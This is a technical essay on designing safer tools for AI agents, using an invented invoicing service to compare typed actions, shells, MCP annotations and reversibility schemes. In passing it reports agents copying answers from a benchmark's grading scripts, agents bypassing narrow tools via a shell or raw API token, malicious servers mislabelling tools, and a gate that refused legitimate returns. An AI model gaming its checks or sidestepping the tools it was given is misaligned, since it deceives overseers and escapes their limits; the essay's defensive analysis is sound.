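The invoicing company now has two kinds of tool. `mark_invoice_paid(invoice_id)` makes one change to one record. `run_report(query)` runs any SQL query, and only its read-only database access stops it from changing data. When a tool can change data, the choice between these two styles determines how many kinds of mistake a model can make with it.

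A narrow typed action does one thing, and each of its arguments has a declared type, such as a date, a whole number or one value from a fixed list. Shells (operating system command lines), SQL consoles and code-execution tools are general interpreters, which run programs supplied as text and can do anything their account permits. The `query` argument in `run_sql(query)` also has a type, string, but that type rules out almost nothing.

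### How types remove errors

A service can check types without seeing the conversation, because it only compares the call with a definition. Several kinds of constraint are useful.

An enumerated argument accepts only listed values. If a company offers `set_invoice_status` with the values `draft`, `sent` and `paid`, a model can't set a made-up status. It also can't use the tool to cancel an invoice, because the company left `void` off the list.

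An identifier from an earlier read refers to one record, whereas a free-text name like "Harbour Bakery" could match several. If the identifier is also long and random, a garbled call is much more likely to fail than to change the wrong customer's record. When a company numbers its 4,000 customers with four digits, a model that garbles a number at random will hit a real customer two times in five. With eight random characters from a set of 32, there are about 1.1 trillion possible identifiers, and a random error hits a real customer about once in 275 million tries.

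In its guide to writing tools, Anthropic reports that replacing cryptic identifiers with meaningful names, or even with simple numbering from zero, made Claude noticeably more precise in retrieval tasks. An identifier such as `harbour-bakery-k7q2m9xd` combines a readable name with a random code, which makes an accidental match unlikely as long as the service requires the whole string to match.

The company can also require the agent to read a record shortly before changing it. `get_customer` could return a signed reference that expires after ten minutes, and the write tool would accept only these references. The service can verify its own signature without storing a session. The agent then can't act on a customer number it found in an email or remembers from last week, although it can still read the wrong customer's record and change it.

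Limiting each call to one target slows a mistake down. With `send_invoice(invoice_id)`, an agent that mistakenly tries to send four hundred invoices has to make four hundred calls, and the company can cap the number of calls per hour. This also slows legitimate bulk work, so the company might accept a list of up to 25 identifiers, but not a filter, which could match any number of invoices.

A tool can catch swapped identifiers by requiring a second field that must match the record. For example, `mark_invoice_paid(invoice_id, amount_due)` would refuse the call if the amount differed from the balance on that invoice. This doesn't help when the model copies both values from the same wrong row.

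The last constraint is that a write tool should require its target, refuse empty strings and asterisks, and reject fields it doesn't recognise. Many APIs treat an omitted filter as "everything", which is convenient for listing records but dangerous for changing them. If the tool ignores unrecognised fields, a model that writes `invoice` instead of `invoice_id` might have its only restriction silently dropped.

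### What schemas fixed in a controlled test

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested the effect of a schema's format separately from the information it carries. They wrote one definition for each tool and generated both a prose description and a JSON Schema (a standard format for declaring the structure of data) from it. A third condition combined the schema with detailed error messages that named the faulty field. The agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. Eight tasks, run with three random seeds in each condition and at each step limit, produced 276 scored runs after 12 exclusions for timeouts.

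Schemas reduced malformed calls from an average of 5.39 per run to 3.72, but calls that fit the schema and were wrong for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Detailed error messages changed neither figure. No run in any condition completed its task.

The model had only half a billion parameters, so the counts are weak evidence about current commercial agents. Part of the rise also comes from the counting method, because a call that fails validation is not counted as wrong for the task. The pattern still matters for tools that take actions, because the service rejects a malformed call but carries out a well-formed wrong one. A schema that only helps the model format its calls could therefore let more wrong actions through. The constraints that catch well-formed errors are the ones that compare a call with the company's records, such as the matching amount.

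An experiment in *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) supports putting such checks in the service. Wang changed only the interface, keeping the task, the underlying system and the model the same. Some versions rejected a write if the record had changed since the agent read it, or made a repeated request harmless. Across three model families, interfaces with this kind of protection cut unsafe changes by 50 percentage points. Wang deliberately injected the failures that these protections address, so the figure doesn't show how often they would help in ordinary use.

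### The case for an interpreter

Narrow tools prevent many errors, but many agent builders still prefer a shell, mostly because it helps get work done.

Models write code well. *Code Mode*, a September 2025 Cloudflare post by Varda and Pai, argues that models have learned from code in millions of open-source projects but have seen only contrived examples of tool calls. Code can also combine steps. When an agent calls tools one at a time, the model has to read each result and copy the relevant part into the next call, whereas a program can pass the value directly. This can make agents safer, since a program that passes on a customer's identifier can't mistype it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, mentions copying errors as a risk with large documents.

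Long tool lists also use up context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of five MCP servers whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. It lists choosing the wrong tool and sending wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names.

There are two main remedies. One loads tool definitions only when the model searches for them. The other, programmatic tool calling, has the model write a program that calls the tools, so that intermediate results stay out of its context. Cloudflare combined the two ideas in early 2026. Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes an MCP server with only two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, through which an agent can reach all of Cloudflare's more than 2,500 API endpoints by writing JavaScript. The companies report these savings:

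| Source | Comparison | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All tool definitions loaded, against only those needed (worked example) | 150,000 | 2,000 |
| Anthropic | More than 50 tools loaded, against searching for tools | about 77,000 | about 8,700 |
| Anthropic | Direct calls, against programmatic calls (average on complex research tasks) | 43,588 | 27,297 |
| Carey | One tool per Cloudflare endpoint, against two tools | 1.17 million | about 1,000 |

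The largest token savings come from comparisons with designs that few people would choose, such as a server with 2,500 separate tools, which would overflow most models' context. The 37% saving from programmatic calls is an average over tasks and is the most useful guide to what a builder might gain.

Researchers have also compared interfaces by how much work agents finish. The 2024 SWE-agent paper reported that a model repaired more software with special tools for viewing, searching and editing code than with an ordinary Linux shell. By 2025 the project had released mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell.

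*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to office work, testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. In the simulated company, Opus scored 44.9% with typed tools and 69.4% with only Bash, a common shell, and the cost per task fell from $1.20 to $0.37. GPT-5.5 improved by a similar amount. On the professional tasks, Bash's advantage was only 5 to 7 points. Adding typed tools to Bash produced no detectable gain.

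The researchers wrote the 60 typed tools for the simulated company, and these covered fewer operations than the shell, which may explain some of the gap. Programmatic tool calling scored roughly the same as direct calls, 3.5 points better on one benchmark and 1.5 worse on the other, while using 15% to 57% fewer tokens. That supports the companies' claims about cost more than Varda and Pai's claim that models do better when they write code. Much of the shell's advantage probably came from its wider reach.

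### How little the comparisons say about safety

*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares MCP tools with command-line programs on 14 dimensions. It rates command lines better on setup, speed and cost, but MCP better on security, because command-line tools "grant full capability by default" while MCP connectors offer only the operations that someone declared. This describes the defaults fairly, but a provider can declare `run_sql` as an MCP tool, as the invoicing company first did.

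The format matters less for safety than the set of operations behind it. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) built MCP and command-line versions of the same actions and ran both through the same validation and execution code. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on simulated household tasks, but did slightly better with MCP on simulated shopping. Neither format was consistently better across six models. A provider can therefore build a narrow command-line program if that suits its users, but it should test the change, because the same model may behave quite differently.

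Mak and colleagues and Shi and colleagues measured success and cost but didn't count harmful actions. No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of how much damage agents do with narrow tools and with shells. The nearest evidence is a side observation by Mak and colleagues. During development, agents with a shell sometimes found the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and took the answers from them. Others read the files that defined the simulated coworkers instead of messaging them. The researchers had to block access to the repository and encrypt the coworkers' files. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, and the shell let them do it in ways the researchers hadn't thought to block.

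### Designs in between

Some designs let the model write programs but limit what the programs can do. In the version that Varda and Pai describe, the model's code runs in an isolated sandbox with no internet access and can reach the outside world only through the tools the agent is connected to. A supervising program holds the access keys and adds them to each request, so the code can't leak them. If the invoicing service were connected this way, a program could loop through invoices and add up totals, but every change would still pass through a typed tool and its checks.

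Such a loop can also repeat a mistake a thousand times in a few seconds, so per-hour caps matter more. Calling tools from code changes how a person approves the calls. With Anthropic's programmatic calling, each call inside the program reaches the agent builder's software as a separate request, and the builder has to mark a tool before code may call it. The builder could let code call `list_invoices` but allow only direct calls to `send_invoice`. Cloudflare's `execute()` runs the whole program on the server, so the host receives a single call containing a script, and a user who has to approve it would need to read JavaScript.

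Carey's design also withholds the credential, but it gives the code a function that can send requests to the entire API. According to Cloudflare's documentation, "Code execution does not replace authorization." The sandbox protects the key and keeps the program away from other systems, but it doesn't stop a valid request that deletes a website's settings by mistake. Whether such a request succeeds depends on the permissions the user selects when connecting and on the API's own rules.

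Anthropic notes that running agent-written code requires isolation, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need. Mak and colleagues recommend a plain shell where the organisation can isolate it, and programmatic calling where policy requires a fixed list of actions.

It makes sense for the invoicing company to keep `run_report` but offer no SQL for writing. The read-only role and its restricted views already guard against most of the risks of free-form read queries. The company makes few enough kinds of changes to invoices and customers that it can write a separate action for each.

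### Merging tools and splitting them

A provider that writes separate actions has to decide how many to offer. Anthropic advises merging actions. It suggests one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it, instead of separate tools to list users, list events and create an event. It also suggests a single `get_customer_context` tool instead of three that each fetch part of a customer's history. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that Claude Code has about 20 tools and that its team sets a high bar for adding more, because each one gives the model another option to think about.

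The same post describes a case where a separate tool helped. The team wanted Claude to ask users multiple-choice questions. They first added a field for questions to an existing planning tool, which confused the model. They then told Claude to write the questions in a particular text format, but it added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. A dedicated tool with defined fields worked much better.

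Merging several tools into one is safer when their steps should all happen together. Suppose closing a customer's account means cancelling reminders, stopping recurring invoices and changing the status. With a separate tool for each step, an agent that stops after the first leaves the account half closed. A single `close_customer_account` tool can make all three changes in one database transaction, which either completes or changes nothing.

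Merging unrelated operations behind an `action` argument makes a tool harder to validate and control. In a tool like `manage_customer(action, ...)`, updating an address and deleting the customer need different fields, so a simple schema has to make most fields optional, and a missing field is no longer an error. The host also approves the tool as a whole, and the provider labels it as a whole, so an address change gets the same treatment as a deletion. JSON Schema can express some conditions between fields, but Anthropic notes that a schema doesn't convey which combinations make sense.

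Advice to merge tools and advice to split them mostly address different problems, since Anthropic's examples of merging are about saving context and finishing tasks. A provider can merge steps that should succeed or fail together, and split operations that need different permissions or have consequences of different severity. Letting the model search for tools on demand also reduces the drawbacks of splitting. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 88.1% when it could search for tools instead of loading them all.

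Providers should review merged and split tools as models improve, since some may no longer be needed. The Claude Code team removed a to-do list tool because newer models no longer needed the reminder and stuck to the list too rigidly. But a rule that the service won't delete a customer with recent invoices remains useful, because better models make fewer wrong calls but can still make one, and the rule limits the damage.

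### A narrow tool beside a shell

A narrow tool gives little protection if the agent can get the same effect another way. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at a Brazilian software company. The agent has an `edit` tool that replaces a specified piece of text, because models tended to drop parts of a file when they rewrote it whole. It also has a shell, which can overwrite any file. The team concluded that this overlap makes restricting one tool ineffective, and that safety rules have to cover the whole set of tools.

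An agent can bypass a narrow tool without being hostile. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an experiment on the cost of MCP tools and command lines, in which agents often ignored the interface they had been told to use. Telling an agent to prefer the narrow tool is therefore weak protection. Independent developers may also want the shell. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs worked better for him.

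A shell becomes much more dangerous when the agent can also find a token for the provider's raw API. The agent can then write a deletion request itself instead of using the provider's tools, as happened in the PocketOS case.

The invoicing company's twelve-month rule still applies on this route if the service itself enforces it. The company can also issue agents a token that the raw API accepts only for the actions the agents' tools offer. The company can't stop the bookkeeper from leaving an administrator's token in a file the agent can read, but the agent builder can reduce that risk by running the shell in an environment that contains no credentials.

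### Reworking `delete_customer`

The company replaces `delete_customer(name)` with a tool that deletes only closed accounts:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_closed_customer",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_ref": {"type": "string", "minLength": 20},
      "billing_postcode": {"type": "string", "minLength": 3}
    },
    "required": ["customer_ref", "billing_postcode"],
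    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

`customer_ref` is the signed reference that `get_customer` returns. The two bakeries have different postcodes but the same name, so the check would pass for either if the second field were the customer's name.

When a call arrives, the service checks the reference's signature and expiry time, and whether it belongs to the caller's account. It then compares the postcode with the record, confirms that the customer's status is closed, and looks for invoices from the past twelve months. It deletes that one customer only if every check passes.

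Suppose the bookkeeper again asks the agent to get rid of the old Harbour Bakery account. If the agent sends the name, the service refuses because the name isn't a valid reference. If the agent looks up both bakeries and mixes up their details, the service refuses because the postcode doesn't match. If it picks the open bakery and copies both fields correctly, the status check blocks the request.

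The status check works only if the agent can't change the status on its own. If the company also gives agents `close_customer_account`, an agent that has confused the two bakeries could close the open one and then try to delete it. The twelve-month rule would still block the deletion, because an open bakery normally has recent invoices, but a seasonal customer might have none. The company therefore lets agents delete only accounts that a person closed on the website. If two closed customers are both called Harbour Bakery, the agent can still delete the wrong one without failing any check.

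## Declaring in the schema which actions cannot be undone

When an agent calls `delete_closed_customer`, the host has to decide whether to forward the call or ask the bookkeeper first. It has little information about the tool beyond the definition that the provider published. Annotations are a standard way for the provider to mark, in that definition, what a tool can do to the user's data. They don't block calls, as the annotation-only server in Yao and colleagues' experiment showed, but a host can use them to decide when to ask the user first.

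### MCP's four hints

MCP has four yes-or-no annotations about behaviour. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol lists their defaults and an example of what a host can do with each:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation dialog if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Show a warning first |
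| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | Check the output for planted instructions |

A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that changes data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Hosts vary in how strictly they do this.

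The word "hint" is a compromise. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, thought hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification left each host to decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for its Java library, is closer to Hosmer's view and warns hosts never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The developer of a malicious server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, and the protocol has no way to detect the false label.

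Even honest annotations have limits, because each one describes a whole tool rather than a single call. If `set_invoice_status` emails the customer when the new status is `sent` but only updates a field when it is `paid`, one set of flags has to cover both calls. Flags also don't account for the other tools in the session. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone but much riskier beside a tool that can post to the web.

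The model may never see the flags either. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small open models on simulated office tools. Their first models saw only each tool's name, description and parameters. They learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools, but largely stopped doing so with unfamiliar ones. Adding the flags to the tool descriptions improved this only a little.

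### Destructive is not the same as irreversible

The Model Context Protocol's `destructiveHint` flag separates deleting and overwriting from adding. By that definition, emailing an invoice isn't destructive, because it only adds a message to the customer's inbox. A provider who follows the protocol's advice to set the flag to false for additive operations would therefore mark `send_invoices` as non-destructive, although nobody can recall the emails. Moving a customer's record to a trash folder is destructive under the same definition, even if anyone can restore it for a month.

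Kovalenko and Redchych classify a tool as destructive if its effect can't be undone because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email therefore counts as destructive, but moving a meeting doesn't.

A yes-or-no flag also can't describe partial remedies. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If an annotation had distinguished the two bookings, the agent's software could have made the flight booking last. The paper lists eight capabilities that software needs from tools to keep a multi-step job consistent, such as learning whether an uncertain call took effect or cancelling one that did. The hints partly cover one of them, recognising repeated calls.

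### How many tools carry the hints

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the locally installed JavaScript packages in MCP's public registry and tried to start each one. Only 195 ran, and they offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Providers seem to decide about annotations once for the whole server, perhaps because a framework or template sets them, though Afsar didn't investigate why. In a smaller set that Afsar picked by hand from reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations.

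Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on remote servers in July 2026 and found at least one hint on 74.0%. One publisher accounts for 45.0% of all the tools counted and sets all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to 52.8%, which is much closer to Afsar's figure for local servers.

Information about whether a tool is destructive, which matters most for limiting damage, is scarcer. Only 12.9% of the remote tools have a meaningful `destructiveHint`, because the rest either omit it or are also marked read-only. Just 3.1% are marked as destructive, but this doesn't show that few tools are destructive, since a missing flag counts as destructive by default. A host that follows the default would therefore warn about many harmless tools, while ignoring it would mean missing dangerous ones.

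### Proposals for more annotations

In March 2026 five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, set up an interest group to consider them together. The group has facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI and can only recommend changes. Its agenda lists four drafts, covering checks before a call, labels for trust and sensitive data, a broader set of annotations, and model preferences. One open question is whether annotations should be able to change from call to call, which would address the `set_invoice_status` problem.

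Changes to annotations have been slow to reach the standard. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, expected the main changes in the July 2026 specification to concern sessions, authorization and JSON Schema, and did not mention annotations. Trofimov and Novikov still described four hints in September. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to a November post on the Model Context Protocol Blog. The new regular schedule requires a proposal to be final and merged two and a half months before a release, so the deadline for that version would be mid-January.

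A provider that doesn't want to wait can put its own field in `_meta`, a part of the tool definition reserved for custom data. Standard hosts won't act on a field they don't recognise, so this helps mainly where one organisation runs both the server and the host.

### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose a richer scheme, Reversibility Classes, which they published in November 2026 with software and draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Every call falls into one of five classes. The examples here come from the invented invoicing service:

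| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes | Act | Look up a customer |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private note |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Take a payment that is refundable minus a fee |
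| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Email an invoice |

Exact restoration, the R1 condition, requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the agent already has permission to write it back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first requirement. Deleting a public message after people have read it does not meet the third.

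A call's class can depend on its arguments. Each tool starts with a cautious base class, and an ordered list of rules lowers it for particular calls. The invoicing company could give `set_invoice_status` a base class of R4 and add a rule that a call with the status `paid` is R1, provided that the change sends no email and the agent can restore the old status. Calls with a missing status, or with a status the company adds later, stay at R4. In keeping with fail-safe defaults, Waghmare and Sufi recommend rules that match a specific safe form. Unclassified tools are R4.

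An organisation can also lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, for example by copying a file before the agent edits it. If the software can't confirm that the copy exists before the call, the original class applies. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

#### Comparison with the hints

Waghmare and Sufi converted MCP's hints into classes and compared them with their draft labels for 481 tools. The two agreed on 363 tools. The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 and a less cautious one for 33. Under the hints, 20 tools that needed a person's approval according to the labels would have run without it.

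One conversion rule accounts for 81 of the 118 differences, according to their published cross-tabulation. The rule puts every tool that reaches outside parties and isn't flagged as read-only in R4. The 81 include 22 tools that are read-only according to the labels but weren't flagged that way. A less strict conversion would have produced more agreement. The 33 differences in the other direction are more worrying, if the labels are right.

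The labels are doubtful, though. In the AI-assisted review mentioned earlier, Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. The R1 class did worst. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, the review kept one in R1, moved 15 to R2 and put the other 15 in R3 or R4. R1 labels most need to be right because they let an agent change things without asking. The software passed all 738 tests of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the code follows them.

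#### Replay of recorded runs

Such a scheme is meant to let a host ask for approval less often by telling it which actions can be undone. The replay of recorded agent runs described earlier gives little support for this. The Reversibility Classes software, the rule in that replay that also watched for web use after reading data, paused slightly more often than the plain split between reads and writes. A rule that stopped only at high-severity actions paused 1,087 times, a little over half as often, but caught only 9 of the 29 traceable attack actions.

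Saving a copy of a file before adding to it hardly helped. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a saved copy, and 14 of those were in runs under attack. In the ordinary runs, the copies removed one pause. The benefit might be larger in tasks with more private file editing.

#### Does "undo" work?

The recovery experiments are more informative, because they ran real undo operations and compared the result with the starting state:

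- **Files.** Restoring a saved copy worked when nobody else had touched the file. If a colleague had edited it after the agent, the restore erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful procedure compared the three versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but only when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line it left the file alone. If the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, it withheld the agent's edit.
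- **Git, the version-control system.** The documented undo for a commit, a saved set of changes, restored everything in the ordinary case. During an unfinished merge of two lines of work, it lost Git's record of the merge. If a colleague had added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.
- **SQLite, a small database.** Dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. The tool for updates commits each change before it returns, so a later rollback command has nothing to undo. Saving the old values and writing them back worked, and if the row had changed in the meantime the procedure left it alone.
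- **Browsers.** After the agent closed a tab with an unsaved draft, reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich text editor were gone in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims and used small synthetic examples, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. They show that a "reversible" flag is incomplete unless it states its conditions. They also show that comparing the final state with the starting state is a poor test on its own, since the two matched in the SQLite case even though somebody's data was lost.

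### POLAR

*Reversibility Classes* assigns each call a level. A different approach declares how tools relate to one another and lets software work out whether a way back exists. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe such a system for small models. An expert writes down, for every tool that changes something, one or more of five relations:

- `inverse_of`: one tool exactly reverses another, as an invented `mark_invoice_unpaid` would reverse `mark_invoice_paid`.
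- `bounded_reversibility`: calling the tool again can reverse its effect while some condition holds, such as changing a reminder's date before the reminder goes out.
- `compensates`: another tool makes up for the effect at some cost, as a credit note does for a wrong invoice.
- `irreversibly_consumes`: the call uses something up for good, such as a single-use voucher.
- `external_side_effect`: the call reaches somebody outside, as an email does.

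Before a call runs, the software searches these relations for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step *u* between 0 and 1. An inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the relation. A bounded step scores *w* if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), where loss is the expert's estimate of what remains unrecovered. The other two relations score 0. The weakest step determines the score of the whole sequence π:

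φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

The gate refuses any call that scores below 0.80 or lacks a complete undo sequence. If the invoicing company gave a credit note a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score would be 0.855 and the call would go through. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and the gate would refuse the call. One advantage is that a person can inspect the reason for each refusal. But the gate never carries out the undo sequence, so the score is only as reliable as what the expert wrote.

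Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, with 150 attempted runs for each. On the airline tasks, the scores of four models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points, while those of the two strongest fell. On the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B, the largest model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

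The 1,745 refused calls suggest why. Just over half had no complete undo sequence, and nearly all the rest had an external side effect. In the shop, the gate mostly refused returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately ask for. Kang and colleagues didn't label which refusals prevented harm, and the task score doesn't measure prevented harm.

Kang and colleagues' ablation, a test with parts of the system removed, casts more doubt on the gains. The airline's declarations contain no exact inverses, so a version that accepted only exact inverses refused nearly every change. With one small model, that version gained 0.087 points and the full system gained 0.080. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that searching for an undo sequence beats refusing almost everything. A policy that asks the user might suit the shop better, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

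Irreversibility is a better reason to check a call more carefully than to refuse it. A gate that refuses every irreversible call also blocks useful ones, such as emailing invoices, which most customers want.

### Who checks that a flag is true

Model Context Protocol suggests a test for proposed annotations. If an annotation is still useful when some servers get it wrong, it can be a hint. If it is useful only when true, the provider needs a contract that the authorization layer or the runtime enforces.

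This test gives different answers for the two values of the irreversibility flag. Marking an action as irreversible is useful even if the provider is careless or hostile, because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt, though enough of those would teach users to click through. It is riskier to rely on such a provider's claim that an action can be undone, because the host may then skip the prompt. A sensible host would accept warnings from any server, but believe that an action can be undone only if it has reason to trust the server.

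Nothing in the protocol checks either value. Providers are in the best position to check them because they have the code and can run the tool against test data. They could also derive the flag from something the service enforces. For example, the invoicing company could write one setting per tool, `access: read` or `access: write`, and have its server use that setting both to choose the database role and to generate `readOnlyHint`. Then a tool marked read-only can't update a customer record even if a programmer mistakenly gives it code to do so. Emails and other effects outside the database need separate restrictions, such as limiting which tools can reach the mail system.

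Where derivation isn't possible, the company can test. Kovalenko and Redchych replay an agent's recorded calls and use each tool's declared effects to detect a repeated write or an unconfirmed deletion. A provider can turn the same method on the declarations themselves, running each tool on a copy of the database and comparing the data before and after:

- If a tool is marked read-only, nothing may differ.
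- If it is marked non-destructive, every record that existed before must still be there unchanged.
- If it is marked idempotent, a second identical call must leave the data as the first one did.
- If it has a declared undo, running the undo must restore the original data. The test should then repeat this with another user's change in between and check that the change survives.
- If it is marked as closed-world, it must not contact any outside address.

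A release should fail if a test fails or a flag is missing. These tests can catch a wrong flag, but they can't prove that a flag is right for every input, because they cover only the arguments and situations somebody tried. For example, the Git undo would have passed a test that used only ordinary commits.

### Flags for `send_invoices`

Suppose `send_invoices` now takes a list of up to 25 invoice identifiers. The company publishes these flags with it:

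```json
{
  "name": "send_invoices",
  "annotations": {
    "title": "Email invoices to customers",
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.example.invoicing/undo": {
      "class": "R4",
      "reason": "Customers receive the emails"
    }
  }
}
```

All four values are the defaults, but the company writes them out because some hosts ignore the defaults. `idempotentHint` is false because a repeated call emails the customers again, and `openWorldHint` is true because the messages leave the service.

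The right value for `destructiveHint` is debatable. Under a literal reading of the definition, it should be false, since sending an invoice only adds something. The company sets it to true because it is the only standard hint that prompts a host to warn the user, and because a needless warning does less harm than 25 wrong emails. The field in `_meta` records the actual reason for hosts and agent builders who choose to read it.

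A test checks the flags by running `send_invoices` twice against a fake mail server and counting the messages. If a programmer later makes the service ignore repeated requests, the second call will send nothing, and the company can change `idempotentHint` to true. No code change will make it possible to recall delivered emails. The flags are the same for one correct invoice and for 25 wrong ones, so a host that warns on every call doesn't help the bookkeeper tell them apart.

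## Descriptions, error messages and responses that steer agents away from mistakes

Tool descriptions, error messages and results all enter the model's context, so a tool's provider writes part of what the model reads before a call, after a failed call and after a successful one.

This text can help prevent mistakes that the service can't detect, such as deleting a bakery's record when the bookkeeper only wanted the bakery off a mailing list. The model has both her request and the tool's description, so a sentence in the description about when not to delete may change its choice. Better text can make harmful calls rarer, but like any measure that only informs the model, it can't block them.

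### Descriptions

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, including the specialist terms and the relationships between records that experienced staff take for granted. For a tool that changes data, the description should cover the effect, the scope, the cases that call for a different tool, and anything the agent must call first. The invoicing company might write this for `delete_closed_customer`:

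```text
Deletes one customer whose account is already closed and hides
all of that customer's invoices. The account owner can restore
them for 30 days. Use this only when the user wants the record
deleted. To stop emails, use stop_reminders instead. Call
get_customer first to obtain customer_ref. If two customers
share a name, ask the user which one they mean.
```

The mention of `stop_reminders` is meant for the mailing-list request. The last sentence is meant to prevent a mix-up between two closed customers with the same name, which none of the service's checks would catch.

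Names matter too, especially when several servers share a session. If the bookkeeper also connects a sales database with its own `delete_customer`, the model has to tell two similar tools apart. Anthropic suggests giving each service's tools a common prefix, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`, and using unambiguous argument names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. It found that the effect of putting the service's name at the start or the end of a tool's name varied by model, so a provider should test both.

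In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with the underlying code on 10,831 MCP servers and sorted the faults into 18 kinds. They found 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, 3,449 of arguments described with the wrong meaning and 773 of undocumented side effects. A language model did much of the sorting, so the counts are approximate.

The researchers then measured how descriptions affect which tool a model picks. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, 1,000 requests covering ten types of server. They varied one quality of the description at a time and replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that names couldn't influence the choice.

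| Quality of the description | Selected when good | Selected when poor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy: the text matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness: arguments, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

When users made short, vague requests, functionality mattered even more, at 14.2 points. This supports stating a tool's purpose clearly, but the experiment measured whether the model picked the tool, not whether using it was right. Leaving a side effect out of a deletion tool's description might barely change how often a model picks the tool but still cause it to delete the wrong thing.

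#### Descriptions that warn of misuse

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested safety more directly in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They studied flaws in which user-supplied text ends up in a sensitive operation, such as a system command or a file path. For example, an attacker might ask a tool that converts web pages to fetch an address inside a company's private network.

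The researchers left the flawed code alone and added warnings to the tool descriptions. Each warning listed the sensitive operation, the arguments that could carry hostile input, the likely type of attack and the requests to refuse. They ran 792 attack prompts against GPT-4o, using tools from 45 servers. Without warnings, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. A general warning about this class of flaw reduced that to 21.6%, and the tailored warnings reduced it to 6.7%. Asking the model to reconsider each call before making it reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the agent builder has to add that step.

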